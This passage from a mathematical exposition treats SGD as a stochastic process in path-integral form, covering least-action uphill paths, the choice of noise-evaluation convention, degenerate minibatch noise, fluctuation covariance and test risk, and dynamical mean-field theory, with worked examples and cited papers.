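On a smooth path the last term integrates to four times the change in loss. If R is the rise in loss from the start of the path to its end, then

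S = 2R/σ² + ∫₀ᵗ |θ̇ − ∇L|²/(2σ²) ds

The remaining integral cannot be negative, and it is zero when θ̇ = ∇L. The climb with the least action is therefore gradient flow run backwards, and its action is 2R/σ².

During a climb, the noise has to cancel the downhill pull and also move the parameters uphill. Climbing too slowly increases the action because the noise has to cancel the pull for longer, and climbing too fast increases it because the noise has to push harder. If the parameters climb at v times the speed of gradient flow, the action is (1 + v)²/(2v) times R/σ². This factor has its minimum of 2 at v = 1, and is 2.25 at half or double that speed.

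A climb from a minimum reaches the bound only if it has unlimited time, because the gradient vanishes at the minimum and the reversed flow takes infinitely long to leave it. This makes little difference in the table, where the exponent is already within 0.03 of its limit at t = 3.

Ibayashi and Imaizumi (2021), in *Exponential escape efficiency of SGD from sharp minima in non-stationary regime*, complete the square in this way for SGD with isotropic noise, and prove that the least action of a climb is twice the rise in loss. Their next formula, for the average time SGD takes to leave the neighbourhood of a minimum, omits the factor of 2. *Quasi-potential as an implicit regularizer for the loss function* (2019) correctly includes it. For the loss x₁² + x₂² with isotropic noise, it gives 2(x₁² + x₂²) as the quasi-potential, which is the least action over all paths and durations. Because the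 factor is in an exponent, omitting it would make a climb with a weight of exp(−10) appear to have a weight of exp(−5), which is 148 times larger.

The expanded action explains the asymmetry between descent and climb. Since a² + b² ≥ 2ab, the kinetic and gradient terms together contribute at least |θ̇||∇L|/σ² per unit of time, which is at least the absolute rate of change of the loss divided by σ². Over a descent or a climb through a height R, they therefore contribute at least R/σ². Gradient flow attains this minimum on the descent, and its time reversal attains it on the climb. The endpoint term subtracts R/σ² for the descent and adds R/σ² for the climb, so the minimum action without the Laplacian term is zero for the descent and 2R/σ² for the climb.

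Pehle and Slotine (2026), in *Riemannian Optimization in Modular Systems*, start from an action with only the kinetic and gradient terms and use it to derive the equations for training a neural network. Their setting has no noise. They prove the same lower bound, but without an endpoint term gradient ascent does as well as gradient descent, so minimising this action does not by itself explain why training goes downhill. They also show that the energy is zero on both. With constant isotropic noise, and again without the Laplacian, this follows from a factorisation:

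E = (θ̇ − ∇L)·(θ̇ + ∇L)/(2σ²)

The product is zero when either factor is zero. With more than one parameter, it is also zero when the two factors are perpendicular vectors. Pinski and colleagues prove that this perpendicular case occurs only on paths from one saddle to another. A zero-energy path between two critical points must therefore follow the gradient, up or down, if it begins or ends at a minimum or maximum.

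Their three-well function has a zero-energy path of the third kind, which runs directly between the two saddles. Since the saddles are equally high, the lower bound on the action is zero, but the path has to cross a slope, which makes its action positive (0.078 with σ = 1). The alternative path drops into the well at the origin and climbs out again, and its action is twice the height of 2/27, or 0.148.

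### From one minimum to another

According to *A dynamical theory of nucleation for colloids and macromolecules* (2011), the likeliest path between neighbouring minima in the limit of weak noise follows the reversed dynamics up to the critical point on the barrier, then the ordinary dynamics down the other side. Only the climb contributes to the action, so the action needed to reach the new minimum doesn't depend on its depth, although the action needed to return does.

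When a path crosses several barriers, each climb adds to its action. In the three-well function, going from the well at (1, 0) to the one at (0, 1) through the origin takes two climbs and has an action of 0.296. A path that crosses directly from one saddle to the other, without descending to the origin, has an action of 0.226, with 0.148 from its single climb and 0.078 from the crossing. The direct path has the lower action, but over a very long run most transitions go through the origin, because a run can wait in that well until the second climb happens, and waiting there adds nothing to the action.

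The time reversal depends on the drift being the gradient of a function. *Most probable escape paths in perturbed gradient systems* (2024) studies the effect of adding a small force to such a system. The likeliest escape path leaves the reversed route if the force's matrix of derivatives is not symmetric along that route. For plain SGD with constant noise, the drift's matrix of derivatives is minus the Hessian, which is always symmetric. When two networks train against each other, each on its own loss, the matrix for their combined drift is generally not symmetric, so the likeliest escape path from an equilibrium need not be the reverse of the path into it.

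### The uphill path in discrete steps

In the one-parameter example, each step of the two-step path 1, 1.1, 1.21 adds 0.1 times the gradient, so the path is gradient descent with the sign reversed. The loss rises from 0.5 to 0.732, so R = 0.232 and the predicted exponent is −2R/(ησ²) = −4.64. The product of the two one-step densities gave an exponent of −4.42, which makes the discrete path 1.25 times as likely as predicted.

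The discrepancy comes from the finite steps. In discrete form the exponent is −2/η times the sum, over all steps, of the gradient at the start of each step multiplied by the step's length. These products are 0.1 and 0.121, and their sum of 0.221 is less than the true rise in the loss, 0.232, because the gradient grows during each step. The missing 0.011 is the sum of half the square of each step, which is the second-order term in the expansion of the loss. Multiplied by 20, it gives the difference of 0.22. The continuous climb takes 0.19 units of time rather than 0.2, but allowing it exactly 0.2 changes the exponent by only 0.003.

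Dividing the climb into 20 slices, with the noise strength held at η = 0.1, brings the exponent to −4.62. Lowering the learning rate in SGD does not close the gap between the discrete and continuous exponents in this way, because it also weakens the noise. For the most probable climb from the minimum to 1, the SDE gives an exponent of −1/η, while SGD with Gaussian noise gives −1/η + 0.5, because its long-run variance is ησ²/(2 − η). At η = 0.1 these exponents are −10 and −9.5, and at η = 0.01 they are −100 and −99.5. The relative error shrinks with η, but the difference stays at 0.5, so SGD remains 1.65 times as likely to make the climb as the continuous formula predicts.

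The gap is wider in directions of high curvature h, where the SDE understates the variance of SGD most. When ηh = 1, the true minimum action for a climb is half of 2R/σ².

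## Noise that changes with the parameters

With constant noise, a departure from gradient flow of a given size adds the same amount to the action at every θ and in every direction. Minibatch noise is less uniform. In linear regression, for example, the gradient on one example is the prediction error times the input vector. The gradients of different examples therefore differ most along directions in which the inputs vary, and the differences shrink as the errors do. If the model fits every example exactly, all the gradients are zero and the noise disappears. Many analyses of SGD still assume a constant noise covariance, but Veiga and colleagues point out that this is not necessarily a good approximation.

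Some directions also have no noise. For a batch of one, the noise is gᵢ − ∇L, where gᵢ is the gradient on example i. The deviations for all n training examples add up to zero, so they span at most n − 1 directions. A network with a million parameters and 50,000 training examples therefore has at least 950,001 independent directions without noise at any θ.

### The inverse covariance as a metric

Suppose for now that C has an inverse. The Lagrangian is then

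Λ(θ, θ̇) = ½ (θ̇ + ∇L)ᵀ C(θ)⁻¹ (θ̇ + ∇L)

Let vᵢ be the component of θ̇ + ∇L along the i-th eigenvector of C, and λᵢ the noise variance in that direction. Then Λ is the sum of vᵢ²/(2λᵢ). A departure at speed 1 adds 0.5 to Λ along a direction with variance 1, and 50 along a direction with variance 0.01. The matrix C⁻¹ therefore acts as a metric, a rule for measuring lengths that can vary from place to place. A small displacement dθ has squared length dθᵀC⁻¹dθ, which is small along noisy directions and large along low-noise ones. The path between two points with the smallest integral of Λ may therefore be a detour through noisy directions.

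Suppose a model with one parameter predicts θx, and the correct answer is always 0. The input x is √2 in half of the examples and 0 in the rest. The loss is θ² on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average loss is L = θ²/2. With a batch size of one, the gradient is 2θ or 0, so the noise is θ or −θ and its variance is C = θ². The length of a path from 1 to 2 in this metric is ∫dθ/θ = ln 2, the same as from 0.1 to 0.2. Staying still at any positive θ adds ½ to the action per unit of time, because the noise and the gradient it has to cancel are both proportional to θ. The minimum at 0 is infinitely far from every other point, and no run can leave it because the gradient there is zero on every example.

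With several parameters, the cross term in the expanded Lagrangian becomes θ̇ᵀC⁻¹∇L, and its integral generally depends on the path as well as the endpoints. The least-action path uphill then need not be the reverse of gradient flow, and training can settle into a state with circulating probability currents.

### Noise at the start of the step or at the midpoint

The point in a time slice at which one evaluates the noise strength affects the SDE if C varies, but not if C is constant. The Itô convention uses the start of the slice and the Stratonovich convention uses the midpoint.

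In one dimension, write g(θ) = √C(θ) for the noise amplitude. Over a slice Δt, the Itô convention moves the parameter by

δ = −L′(θ)Δt + √η g(θ)ΔW

where ΔW has variance Δt. At the midpoint the amplitude is g(θ + δ/2) ≈ g(θ) + ½g′(θ)δ. The largest part of δ is √η g ΔW, so the midpoint convention adds

√η · ½g′ · √η g ΔW · ΔW = (η/2) g g′ ΔW²

to the move. Since ΔW² is never negative, this does not average to zero. Its mean is (η/2)gg′Δt, and the fluctuations around the mean cancel over many slices. Because C′ = 2gg′, the result is an extra drift of ηC′/4 towards higher noise. To describe the same runs with the midpoint convention, one has to subtract it and use the drift −L′ − ηC′/4. Arnoulx de Pirey, Cugliandolo and colleagues (2023), in *Path integrals and stochastic calculus*, give the corresponding shift for any evaluation point between the start and the end of the slice. They stress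 that no convention is better than another in itself. A drift and a noise amplitude simply do not define a process until one also states the convention.

The SGD update rule determines where to evaluate the noise covariance, just as it does for the gradient. *The Statistics of Stochastic Gradients* (2023) writes the update as the per-example gradients at the current weights, multiplied by random selection variables that do not depend on the weights. The noise covariance is therefore C at θₖ, before the step, as in the Itô convention.

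The shift is of order η, like the error from the finite steps, so a calculation that corrects one should also correct the other. In the example with C = θ² and η = 0.1, the modified loss raises the decay rate of the average θ from 1 to 1.05, as it did for the estimated mean. Reading the corrected SDE with the midpoint convention brings the rate back to 1, so the wrong convention cancels the correction.

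For averages like this one, the mistake fades as η shrinks. For the relative probabilities of paths it does not, because a change of order η in the action becomes a fixed factor once the exponent divides the action by η. The long-run density shows the same effect. In one dimension, if runs settle down at all, the formula of Arnoulx de Pirey and colleagues becomes

p(θ) ∝ (1/C) exp(−(2/η) ∫ L′/C dθ)

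for the Itô convention. The midpoint convention with the same drift has 1/√C in front instead. At a point where C is four times as large as elsewhere, the first factor is a quarter and the second is a half, however small the learning rate. The finite-step correction also changes the density by a factor that does not vanish with η, so neither convention gives the prefactor of SGD exactly without it.

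The Itô action keeps the simple form Λ = (θ̇ + L′)²/(2C), with C at the start of each slice in the normalising factors too. Cugliandolo and Lecomte give the action for a general evaluation point. Inserting the midpoint drift of SGD into their formula gives

Λ = (θ̇ + L′ + ηC′/2)²/(2C) − (η/2)L″ − (η²/8)C″

with C at the midpoint in the normalising factors. Half of the term ηC′/2 comes from the drift shift, and the other half from the change of variables from the noise to the path. When C is constant, only the term with L″ remains of the corrections, which is the one-dimensional version of the Laplacian term.

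### Changing variables inside the action

The midpoint convention is popular because the ordinary chain rule holds for the SDE. In the example, let u = ln θ. The midpoint equation for θ has drift −(1 + η/2)θ and noise amplitude √η θ. Dividing by θ gives

du = −(1 + η/2) dt + √η dW

The noise in u is constant, so the action for u is the integral of (u̇ + 1 + η/2)²/2. Replacing u̇ with θ̇/θ in this integral does not give the correct midpoint action for θ. Even with the correct change of the volume element, dividing time into slices and summing over all paths then gives a total probability of exp(ηt/4) instead of 1. At η = 0.1 and t = 10, this total is 1.28.

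The error comes from a term that is harmless in the SDE. If θ changes by δ in one slice and θ̄ is the midpoint, then ln θ changes by

δ/θ̄ + δ³/(12θ̄³) + …

Since δ is of order √Δt, the cubic term is of order Δt^(3/2), and its sum over 1/Δt slices vanishes as Δt → 0. The exponent of the path weight, however, contains the square of this change divided by 2ηΔt. After the division, the cross term from the square is δ⁴/(12ηθ̄⁴Δt). The mean of δ⁴ is 3η²θ⁴Δt², so each slice contributes ηΔt/4 on average. Over a time t, these contributions add up to the missing ηt/4.

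Cugliandolo and Lecomte found that the chain rule fails in this way in general, even for constant noise with the midpoint convention, whenever the third derivative of the change of variables is nonzero. Arnoulx de Pirey and colleagues show the same failure for a particle in water. Using the chain rule to change variables from the particle's velocity to its kinetic energy works in the SDE, but in the action it misses two terms.

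One remedy is to keep the conventional action and change the rules of calculus. Itô's rule replaces δ² with its mean ηCΔt. Cugliandolo and Lecomte add three more replacements for the higher powers that a change of variables produces in the action:

| Term | Replacement |
|---|---|
| δ³/Δt | 3ηC δ |
| δ⁴/Δt | 3(ηC)² Δt |
| δ⁶/Δt² | 15(ηC)³ Δt |

These rules apply only after the non-Gaussian part of the exponential has been expanded and placed in front of the Gaussian. Inside the exponential, the replacement for δ³/Δt needs an extra term proportional to the square of the coefficient of δ³/Δt, because expanding an exponential also produces the squares of its terms. The same care is needed when converting an action from one evaluation point to another.

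### Covariant actions

The other remedy is to find a covariant action, one that has the same form in every choice of variable under the ordinary chain rule. Stratonovich constructed the first one, and Graham and others derived it again in the 1970s. But these constructions treat paths as smooth, so they do not directly give the probability of the rough paths that training runs take.

Cugliandolo, Lecomte and van Wijland (2018), in *Building a path-integral calculus*, solved this for a single variable by moving the evaluation point slightly away from the midpoint:

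θ̄ = θ + δ/2 + β(θ)δ², with β = g″/(24g′) − g′/(12g)

In the example g = θ, so β = −1/(12θ). If θ goes from 1 to 1.2 in one slice, ln θ changes by 0.18232. Dividing the step of 0.2 by the midpoint gives 0.18182, while dividing it by the shifted point gives 0.18237, with about a tenth of the error. The shift removes the order-δ³ discrepancy, the one that remained in the action.

In the notation for SGD, their Lagrangian is

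Λ = (θ̇ − f)²/(2C) + (η/2)[f′ − fC′/(2C)]

where f = −L′ − ηC′/4 is the midpoint drift. The normalising factors use C at the end of each slice. The formula looks the same as the one for smooth paths, but with the plain midpoint in place of the shifted point it gives wrong probabilities. In the example f is proportional to θ, so the bracket is zero, and Λ becomes the expression that the naive substitution produced. That expression was therefore correct in form, and the mistake was to evaluate it at the midpoint.

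The construction requires noise that never vanishes, which excludes the minimum in the example. Arnoulx de Pirey and colleagues extended it from one variable to any number. In *A covariant fermionic path integral for scalar Langevin processes*, Barci, Cugliandolo and González Arenas (2026) treat the one-variable case without slicing the SDE. They represent the Jacobian with auxiliary variables whose product changes sign when two of them are swapped, and arrive at the same action as in 2018. The agreement is good evidence for the formula, although their method still needs a rule for terms in which two times coincide. They show that this rule amounts to using the shifted evaluation point and the normalisation at the end of the slice.

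SGD in its original parameters does not need a covariant formulation. When the noise is Gaussian, the product of step densities, with C evaluated at the start of each step, is already correct. Such a formulation becomes useful when an analysis switches to other variables, such as the logarithm of a weight.

### Directions without noise

Every Lagrangian so far divides by C, which is impossible when some directions have no noise. If e is such a direction at θ, then C(θ)e = 0. The noise adds nothing to the velocity along e, so any path with nonzero e·(θ̇ + ∇L) has infinite action. The possible paths must therefore satisfy e·θ̇ = −e·∇L, which means they can move along e only as gradient flow would.

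An equivalent form of the cost avoids the inverse. Let G be a matrix with GGᵀ = C, and write the velocity as

θ̇ = −∇L + Gw

where w(t) stands for the noise that produces the path. The cost per unit of time is |w|²/2, using the smallest w that gives the required velocity. If no w does, the path is impossible. Veiga and colleagues use a G with one column per training example, and for SGD this gives w a concrete meaning. A path departs from gradient flow when some examples turn up more often than their fair share and others less often. If example i makes up a fraction qᵢ of the draws during some stretch of training, then with batches of one the cost is (n/2)Σ(qᵢ − 1/n)², as long as no other mix of examples gives the same velocity more cheaply. Noise-free directions are those in which no change in the mix of examples makes a difference.

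In linear regression with more parameters than examples, the gradient on each example is a multiple of its input vector. Directions perpendicular to all the inputs therefore have neither noise nor gradient, and the parameters never move along them. In a neural network, the gradients on the examples change direction as θ changes, so a direction without noise at one point may have noise at another. A path can then sometimes combine permitted moves to reach a place it could not reach directly, just as a car can't move sideways but can still get into a parking space beside it.

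Veiga and colleagues replace C with C + εI, where ε is a small positive number, so that the matrix in the Lagrangian can be inverted. This gives every direction some noise. A departure at speed v along a direction that previously had no noise adds v²/(2ε) to the Lagrangian, while the normalising factor for that direction grows as 1/√ε in every time slice. As ε goes to zero, the weight concentrates on the paths that obey the constraint.

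The order of the limits matters. Veiga and colleagues first let the number of slices go to infinity at fixed ε, then let ε go to zero. In the opposite order, the one-step densities would become infinitely narrow spikes while time was still discrete, leaving no Lagrangian for the continuous limit. The final results can stay finite as ε goes to zero, because quantities such as the covariance of the fluctuations depend on C and not on its inverse. But Veiga and colleagues describe their path integral as heuristic, and they do not prove that the limit exists for a network.

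### A functional for degenerate noise

Wu, Chao and Duan (2026), in *Onsager–Machlup Theory and Transition Pathways for Degenerate Stochastic Systems with Multiplicative Noise*, take a more rigorous route and build the constraint in from the start. They divide the variables into a group x without noise of its own and a group y with noise. A permitted path has to follow the noise-free equation for x exactly, and only departures in y add to its cost. If the noise in y is constant, with C = σ²I in that group, the functional for a gradient drift is

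Λ = |ẏ + ∇ᵧL|²/(2σ²) − (η/2)ΔᵧL, subject to ẋ = −∇ₓL

where the subscripts restrict the derivatives to one group. The Laplacian term covers only the noisy variables. For noise that varies, they first change coordinates so that the noise becomes constant, as ln θ did in the example, apply the formula there and translate the result back.

Plain SGD satisfies the assumptions only in special cases. The same variables must stay noise-free throughout training, but in a network the noise-free directions change with θ. The noise matrix for y must have a bounded inverse, which rules out minima where the model fits every example and the noise vanishes. The coordinate change must also exist. It always does with one noisy variable, but with several, each row of the inverse noise matrix must be the gradient of a function, and most covariances that vary with θ do not meet this condition.

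The proof also covers only thin tubes around paths, with a width that is constant in the new coordinates. In the original variables, these tubes are wider where the noise is stronger. If the width is instead constant in the original variables, the chance of staying inside a tube depends so strongly on the noise along the path that no factor common to all paths cancels it, and the functional doesn't rank these tubes.

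SGD with momentum is a better fit. Minibatch noise acts on the velocity and reaches the parameters only through it. The noise covariance depends only on θ, so multiplying the velocity by the inverse noise matrix makes the noise constant. The covariance must be invertible, which requires more examples than parameters.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on physical systems with two or three variables. For a damped particle whose position has no direct noise, their computed path agreed closely with the exact solution. In a model of Sisyphus cooling, a way of slowing atoms with lasers, the variance of the velocity noise falls from 0.2 at rest towards 0.04 at high speed. Simulated transitions between two wells fluctuated around the computed path.

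### Two parameters and one source of noise

Let the two parameters be x and y, with average loss

L = (x² + y²)/2 − kxy

The training set has two examples, with losses L + x and L − x. With a batch size of one, the gradient noise in x is 1 or −1, and y has no noise. So the diagonal entry of C for x is 1, and all other entries are 0.

If k = 0, the two parameters do not affect each other. The constraint is ẏ = −y, so a run that starts at y = 1 has y = exp(−1) = 0.368 at t = 1, whatever the minibatches were. The probability that y = 0.5 at that time is zero. If C is replaced by C + εI, the minimum action for reaching y = 0.5 at t = 1 is 0.0202/ε, which grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

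If k = ½, the constraint becomes ẏ = −y + x/2, and the noise can steer y through x. To hold y at 1, x has to stay at 2. The gradient of the loss in x is then 2 − ½ = 1.5, and the noise has to cancel it at a cost of 1.5²/2 = 1.125 per unit of time. With ε > 0, the noise in y can do some of the work, so x does not have to be as large, and the lowest cost is 1.125/(1 + 5ε). With η = 0.1, the exponents −S/η are:

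| ε | Reaching y = 0.5 at t = 1, with k = 0 | Holding y at 1 for one unit of time, with k = ½ | Cheapest x for holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.0 | −7.5 | 1.60 |
| 0.01 | −20 | −10.7 | 1.94 |
| 0.001 | −202 | −11.2 | 1.99 |
| limit 0 | −infinity | −11.25 | 2 |

With equal noise of variance 1 in both parameters, holding y at 1 with x at 0.8 would add 0.225 to the action per unit of time, a fifth as much.

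The coupling also lets the SDE reach any pair (x, y) in any positive time t, although the minimum action needed to change y grows as 1/t³ as t shrinks. After a long time, the variance of x settles at 7η/12 and that of y at η/12, even though no minibatch adds noise directly to y.

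## Typical fluctuations around the noise-free run

At a small learning rate, large departures from gradient flow are rare. Most runs stay within a distance of order √η of it, and for them the path weight takes a much simpler form. Let θ̄(t) be the gradient flow path from the starting point, and write a run as

θ(t) = θ̄(t) + √η z(t), with z(0) = 0

Veiga and colleagues put this into the action and expand to second order in the deviation. Along θ̄ the velocity cancels the gradient, so the departure in the Lagrangian is

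θ̇ + ∇L(θ) = √η (ż + Hz) + terms of order η

where H(t) is the Hessian of the loss at θ̄(t). The Lagrangian contains the square of this departure, so its first nonzero term is of order η. The covariance C also changes slightly when a run leaves θ̄, but the change multiplies a square that is already of order η, so at this order C keeps its value on θ̄. The action becomes

S ≈ (η/2) ∫₀ᵗ (ż + Hz)ᵀ C⁻¹ (ż + Hz) ds

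and the path weight exp(−S/η) becomes

exp(−½ ∫₀ᵗ (ż + Hz)ᵀ C⁻¹ (ż + Hz) ds)

The learning rate cancels. The exponent is quadratic in z, so z is a Gaussian process with mean zero. If C has no inverse, we replace it with C + εI and let ε go to zero at the end of the calculation.

### An equation for the covariance

The same weight belongs to the linear SDE dz = −Hz dt + √C dW, with H and C evaluated on θ̄. Over a short time dt, z turns into (I − H dt)z plus an independent Gaussian kick with covariance C dt. Multiplying the result by its own transpose and averaging gives an equation for the covariance V(t) = E[zzᵀ]:

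dV/dt = −HV − VH + C, with V(0) = 0

Along a direction of curvature h, the Hessian terms shrink the variance at the rate 2h if h is positive and make it grow if h is negative. The noise supplies new variance through C. The solution is

V(t) = ∫₀ᵗ U(t,s) C(θ̄(s)) U(t,s)ᵀ ds

The matrix U(t,s) turns a small displacement at time s into the displacement that remains at time t. For a constant Hessian it is exp(−H(t−s)). The inverse of C has dropped out. The transition probability is approximately a Gaussian with mean θ̄(t) and covariance ηV(t). (The main text of the paper prints C where the second-order action needs C⁻¹, and leaves η out of this last covariance. The appendix has both right.)

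Everything in the equation comes from a single gradient flow run. The obstacle is the size of V, which has 10¹² entries for a network with a million parameters.

Veiga and colleagues check the formula on a single parameter θ with a quadratic loss, where the curvature and noise strength depend on time but not on θ. The expansion is exact in this case. If the curvature keeps pulling θ toward the minimum and the total noise variance over all time is finite, the variance of θ falls to zero and every run ends exactly at the minimum. They call this pinning.

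When the noise depends on θ, the expansion is approximate. In the earlier one-parameter model with L = θ²/2 and C = θ², starting at 1, gradient flow gives θ̄ = exp(−t) and the covariance equation gives V = t exp(−2t). The exact variance of the SDE is exp(−2t)(exp(ηt) − 1). At η = 0.1, it exceeds the approximation ηV by 5% at t = 1 and by 72% at t = 10, and is 29 times as large at t = 50. The expansion leaves out the fact that runs above θ̄ receive stronger noise than they would at θ̄.

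Negative curvature limits the expansion sooner. Suppose L = (θ² − 1)²/4 and training starts exactly at 0, the top of the barrier between the minima at −1 and 1. Gradient flow stays there. The curvature is −1, so the predicted variance of θ is (ησ²/2)(exp(2t) − 1), which reaches 1 at t = 2.65 if η = 0.01 and σ = 1. By then the runs are moving towards the two minima, and their density has two peaks, which a Gaussian centred on 0 cannot describe.

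Stapmanns and colleagues raise a different objection, that the linearised method is not self-consistent. It computes fluctuations around the noise-free path, but in a nonlinear system these fluctuations move the average away from that path. At a minimum with curvature L″ and third derivative L‴, the average moves by −ησ²L‴/(4L″²), towards the flatter side. (Their printed formula lacks one factor of the curvature.) The shift and the variance are both of order η, so for a neural network both contribute to the effect of noise on the average test loss, and V alone gives only the variance's contribution.

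### The effect of noise on test risk

Veiga and colleagues use the covariance to calculate how much minibatch noise changes the test risk (the expected loss on new examples). They chose a regression model with a linear gradient, so the average does not shift. Each input has d independent standard Gaussian features. The label is a linear function of all d features, with a coefficient vector of norm 1, plus noise of standard deviation μ. Training uses n examples with a batch size of one and adjusts only the weights of p randomly chosen features, leaving the others at zero. The loss is half the squared error.

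Under gradient flow, the model shows double descent. As p grows, the long-run test risk rises to a peak at p = n, where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example, and then falls.

Since z has mean zero and the test risk is quadratic, the noise adds

excess risk(t) = (η/2) E[Tr V(t)]

where the expectation is over the training data and the choice of features. The Hessian is constant. Since the gradient noise in linear regression scales with the prediction errors, replacing all the squared errors with their average gives a noise covariance of C ≈ 2L(θ)H. With L̄(t) for the training loss of gradient flow, the variance vⱼ along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λⱼ obeys

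dvⱼ/dt = 2λⱼ(L̄(t) − vⱼ)

Each variance thus chases the current training loss, quickly in steep directions and slowly in flat ones. The solution is

vⱼ(t) = 2λⱼ ∫₀ᵗ exp(−2λⱼ(t−s)) L̄(s) ds

and the excess risk is η/2 times the expected sum of the vⱼ. Veiga and colleagues then let n, d and p go to infinity together, with α = p/n and ψ = d/n fixed. The eigenvalues follow a known distribution in this limit, the Marchenko-Pastur law, which turns the sum into explicit integrals. The learning rate has to shrink as η = η′/d, because the number of fluctuating parameters grows.

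After a long time every vⱼ equals the final training loss. For α < 1 this gives

excess risk(∞) = (η′/4)(α/ψ)(1 − α/ψ + μ²)(1 − α)

For α > 1 the final training loss is zero, so the noise dies out and the excess is zero. For α < 1, dividing the excess by the test risk of gradient flow gives a relative excess of (η′/2)(α/ψ)(1 − α)². With η′ = 1 and ψ = 2.5, the values Veiga and colleagues use in their simulations, this is at most 3%, at α = 1/3. The noise never lowers the test risk in this model, but that conclusion depends on the gradient being linear. Veiga and colleagues cite work on diagonal linear networks, whose gradient is nonlinear, in which noise improved the outcome of long training from suitable starting weights.

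The simulations used ordinary discrete SGD with d = 1000, n = 400 and η = 0.001, and averaged over 1000 random choices of features. The long-run excess agreed well with the formula on both sides of α = 1. The formula also worked at early times, when the excess is largest above α = 1, and at late times, when the maximum has moved below α = 1. But between about t = 1 and t = 10, or 1000 to 10,000 updates, the formula underestimated the excess. Well below α = 1, discrepancies shrank when d increased from 100 to 1000. Above α = 1, there was no clear sign that the gap around t = 1 was a finite-size effect.

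Veiga and colleagues leave the cause open and suggest trying a more accurate SDE. The order-η correction to the drift is unlikely to be enough, since it changes the decay rates by less than one percent here. A likelier cause is the approximation that C takes its value on θ̄. Noise raises the training loss, and a higher loss produces more noise. In this model the average loss L(t) of the SDE satisfies

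L(t) = L̄(t) + η ∫₀ᵗ Σⱼ λⱼ² exp(−2λⱼ(t−s)) L(s) ds

and the expansion replaces L(s) on the right with L̄(s). The strength of the feedback is the integral of the kernel over all time, κ = ηp/2 = η′α/(2ψ). If all 1000 features are trained, κ is ½, and the excess risk, added up over the whole run, is 1/(1 − κ) = 2 times what the expansion gives. The feedback always raises the excess, and κ stays the same as d grows with η = 1/d, so both the direction of the error and its persistence fit. Below α = 1 the effect on the long-run excess is milder, 11% at α = ½.

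### An auxiliary field in place of the inverse covariance

That calculation needed an average over random training data. In general such averages are awkward in the Onsager-Machlup form, because the action contains the square of ∇L. The Martin-Siggia-Rose-Janssen-De Dominicis (MSRJD) form makes it linear. It comes from writing the Gaussian density of a single time slice as a Fourier integral over an auxiliary vector θ̂:

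p = ∫ dθ̂/(2π)ᵈ exp(iθ̂·(Δθ + ∇L Δt) − (η/2) θ̂ᵀCθ̂ Δt)

where d is again the number of parameters. Multiplying the slices gives

p(θ′, t | θ) = ∫ 𝒟θ 𝒟θ̂ exp(∫₀ᵗ [iθ̂·(θ̇ + ∇L) − (η/2) θ̂ᵀCθ̂] ds)

Integrating over θ̂ restores the Onsager-Machlup weight, so the two forms are equivalent. The form with θ̂ contains neither C⁻¹ nor the determinant of C. Along a direction without noise, the quadratic term is absent and the integral over θ̂ is a delta function that enforces gradient flow. Non-Gaussian noise adds higher powers of θ̂.

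Physicists call θ̂ the response field. If a small push j(t) is added to the velocity, ∇L becomes ∇L − j in the exponent. Differentiating the average of θ(t) with respect to a push at an earlier time s then gives

R(t,s) = −i⟨θ(t)θ̂(s)⟩

This response function measures how much of an earlier push, at time s, remains at time t. For L = θ²/2 it is exp(−(t−s)), the same as U(t,s).

*Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026) applies the method to SGD in linear regression. An indicator for each example and step is 1 if the example is in the minibatch and 0 otherwise. The paper measures the response to a weak external push.

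### From random data to one representative parameter

For every dataset, the probabilities of all the end points add up to one. One can therefore average the exponential over datasets directly, without dividing by a normalising factor that depends on the data. A quadratic loss with a random Hessian shows what happens next. Let

L(θ) = |θ|²/2 − θᵀJθ/2

for N parameters, where J is a symmetric matrix of Gaussian entries with mean zero and variance g²/N. The curvatures then spread from 1 − 2g to 1 + 2g. The gradient is θ − Jθ, so J appears in the exponent only through −i∫θ̂·Jθ ds. Averaging over J turns this term into

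−(g²/2N) ∫∫ [(θ̂(t)·θ̂(s))(θ(t)·θ(s)) + (θ̂(t)·θ(s))(θ(t)·θ̂(s))] dt ds

The parameters now affect each other only through inner products, which are sums over all N parameters. For large N these sums hardly fluctuate, so θ(t)·θ(s)/N converges to a correlation function Q(t,s), and −iθ(t)·θ̂(s)/N converges to the response function R(t,s). Substituting these functions splits the exponent into N identical parts, one for each parameter.

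The first product leaves a term quadratic in θ̂, which is the form that Gaussian noise takes. The second leaves a term linear in θ̂, which is a force. With C = σ²I, a single representative parameter therefore follows

θ̇(t) = −θ(t) + g² ∫₀ᵗ R(t,s)θ(s) ds + u(t) + minibatch noise

where u is Gaussian with covariance g²Q(t,s). Q and R are in turn the correlation and response of this same equation, so one has to solve for them self-consistently. This is dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT). The force depends on the past, so the representative parameter is not Markov, although the full set of N parameters is.

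With g = 0.4, the curvatures run from 0.2 to 1.8. A parameter with curvature 1 and no memory would retain 0.000045 of a push after t = 10. The DMFT response is 0.0045, a hundred times more, because part of the push went into directions of low curvature, where it decays slowly. The equation for one parameter doesn't include these directions explicitly, so the memory force accounts for their effect.

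Real regression losses need an extra step because their gradient is quadratic in the data matrix. For gradient flow, *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) introduces two more fields, one with a component for every example and one with a component for every feature, and enforces their definitions with delta functions. The approximation that makes this tractable resembles the small-η expansion, except that the large number is N instead of 1/η. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) compares this approximation to a non-rigorous large-deviation argument.

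DMFT also fixes the weakness in the test-risk calculation. In the equations of *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* (2026), the force from an example is multiplied by the sum of a time increment and a Brownian increment. The equations evaluate this force on the noisy process itself, so noise that raises the loss also strengthens later noise.

Q and R depend on two times, and solving for them can take a lot of computation. For a recurrent network, *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) derives a correlation function defined by a triple integral and describes a brute-force solution as too computationally demanding.

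### Wide networks and numerical checks

De Dominicis brought the path-integral method to spin glasses, magnets with random interactions, in 1978, and Sompolinsky and Zippelius used it in 1982 to derive their mean-field equations. An early application to SGD was *Dynamical mean-field theory for stochastic gradient descent in Gaussian mixture classification* (Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020), which studied the classification of high-dimensional points drawn from a mixture of Gaussian clouds. In *Rigorous dynamical mean field theory for stochastic gradient descent methods*, Gerbelot, Troiani and colleagues (2022) proved such equations for a class of models trained on Gaussian data, including shallow networks. Their equations match those that physicists obtain by discretising their dynamical mean-field theory for gradient flow.

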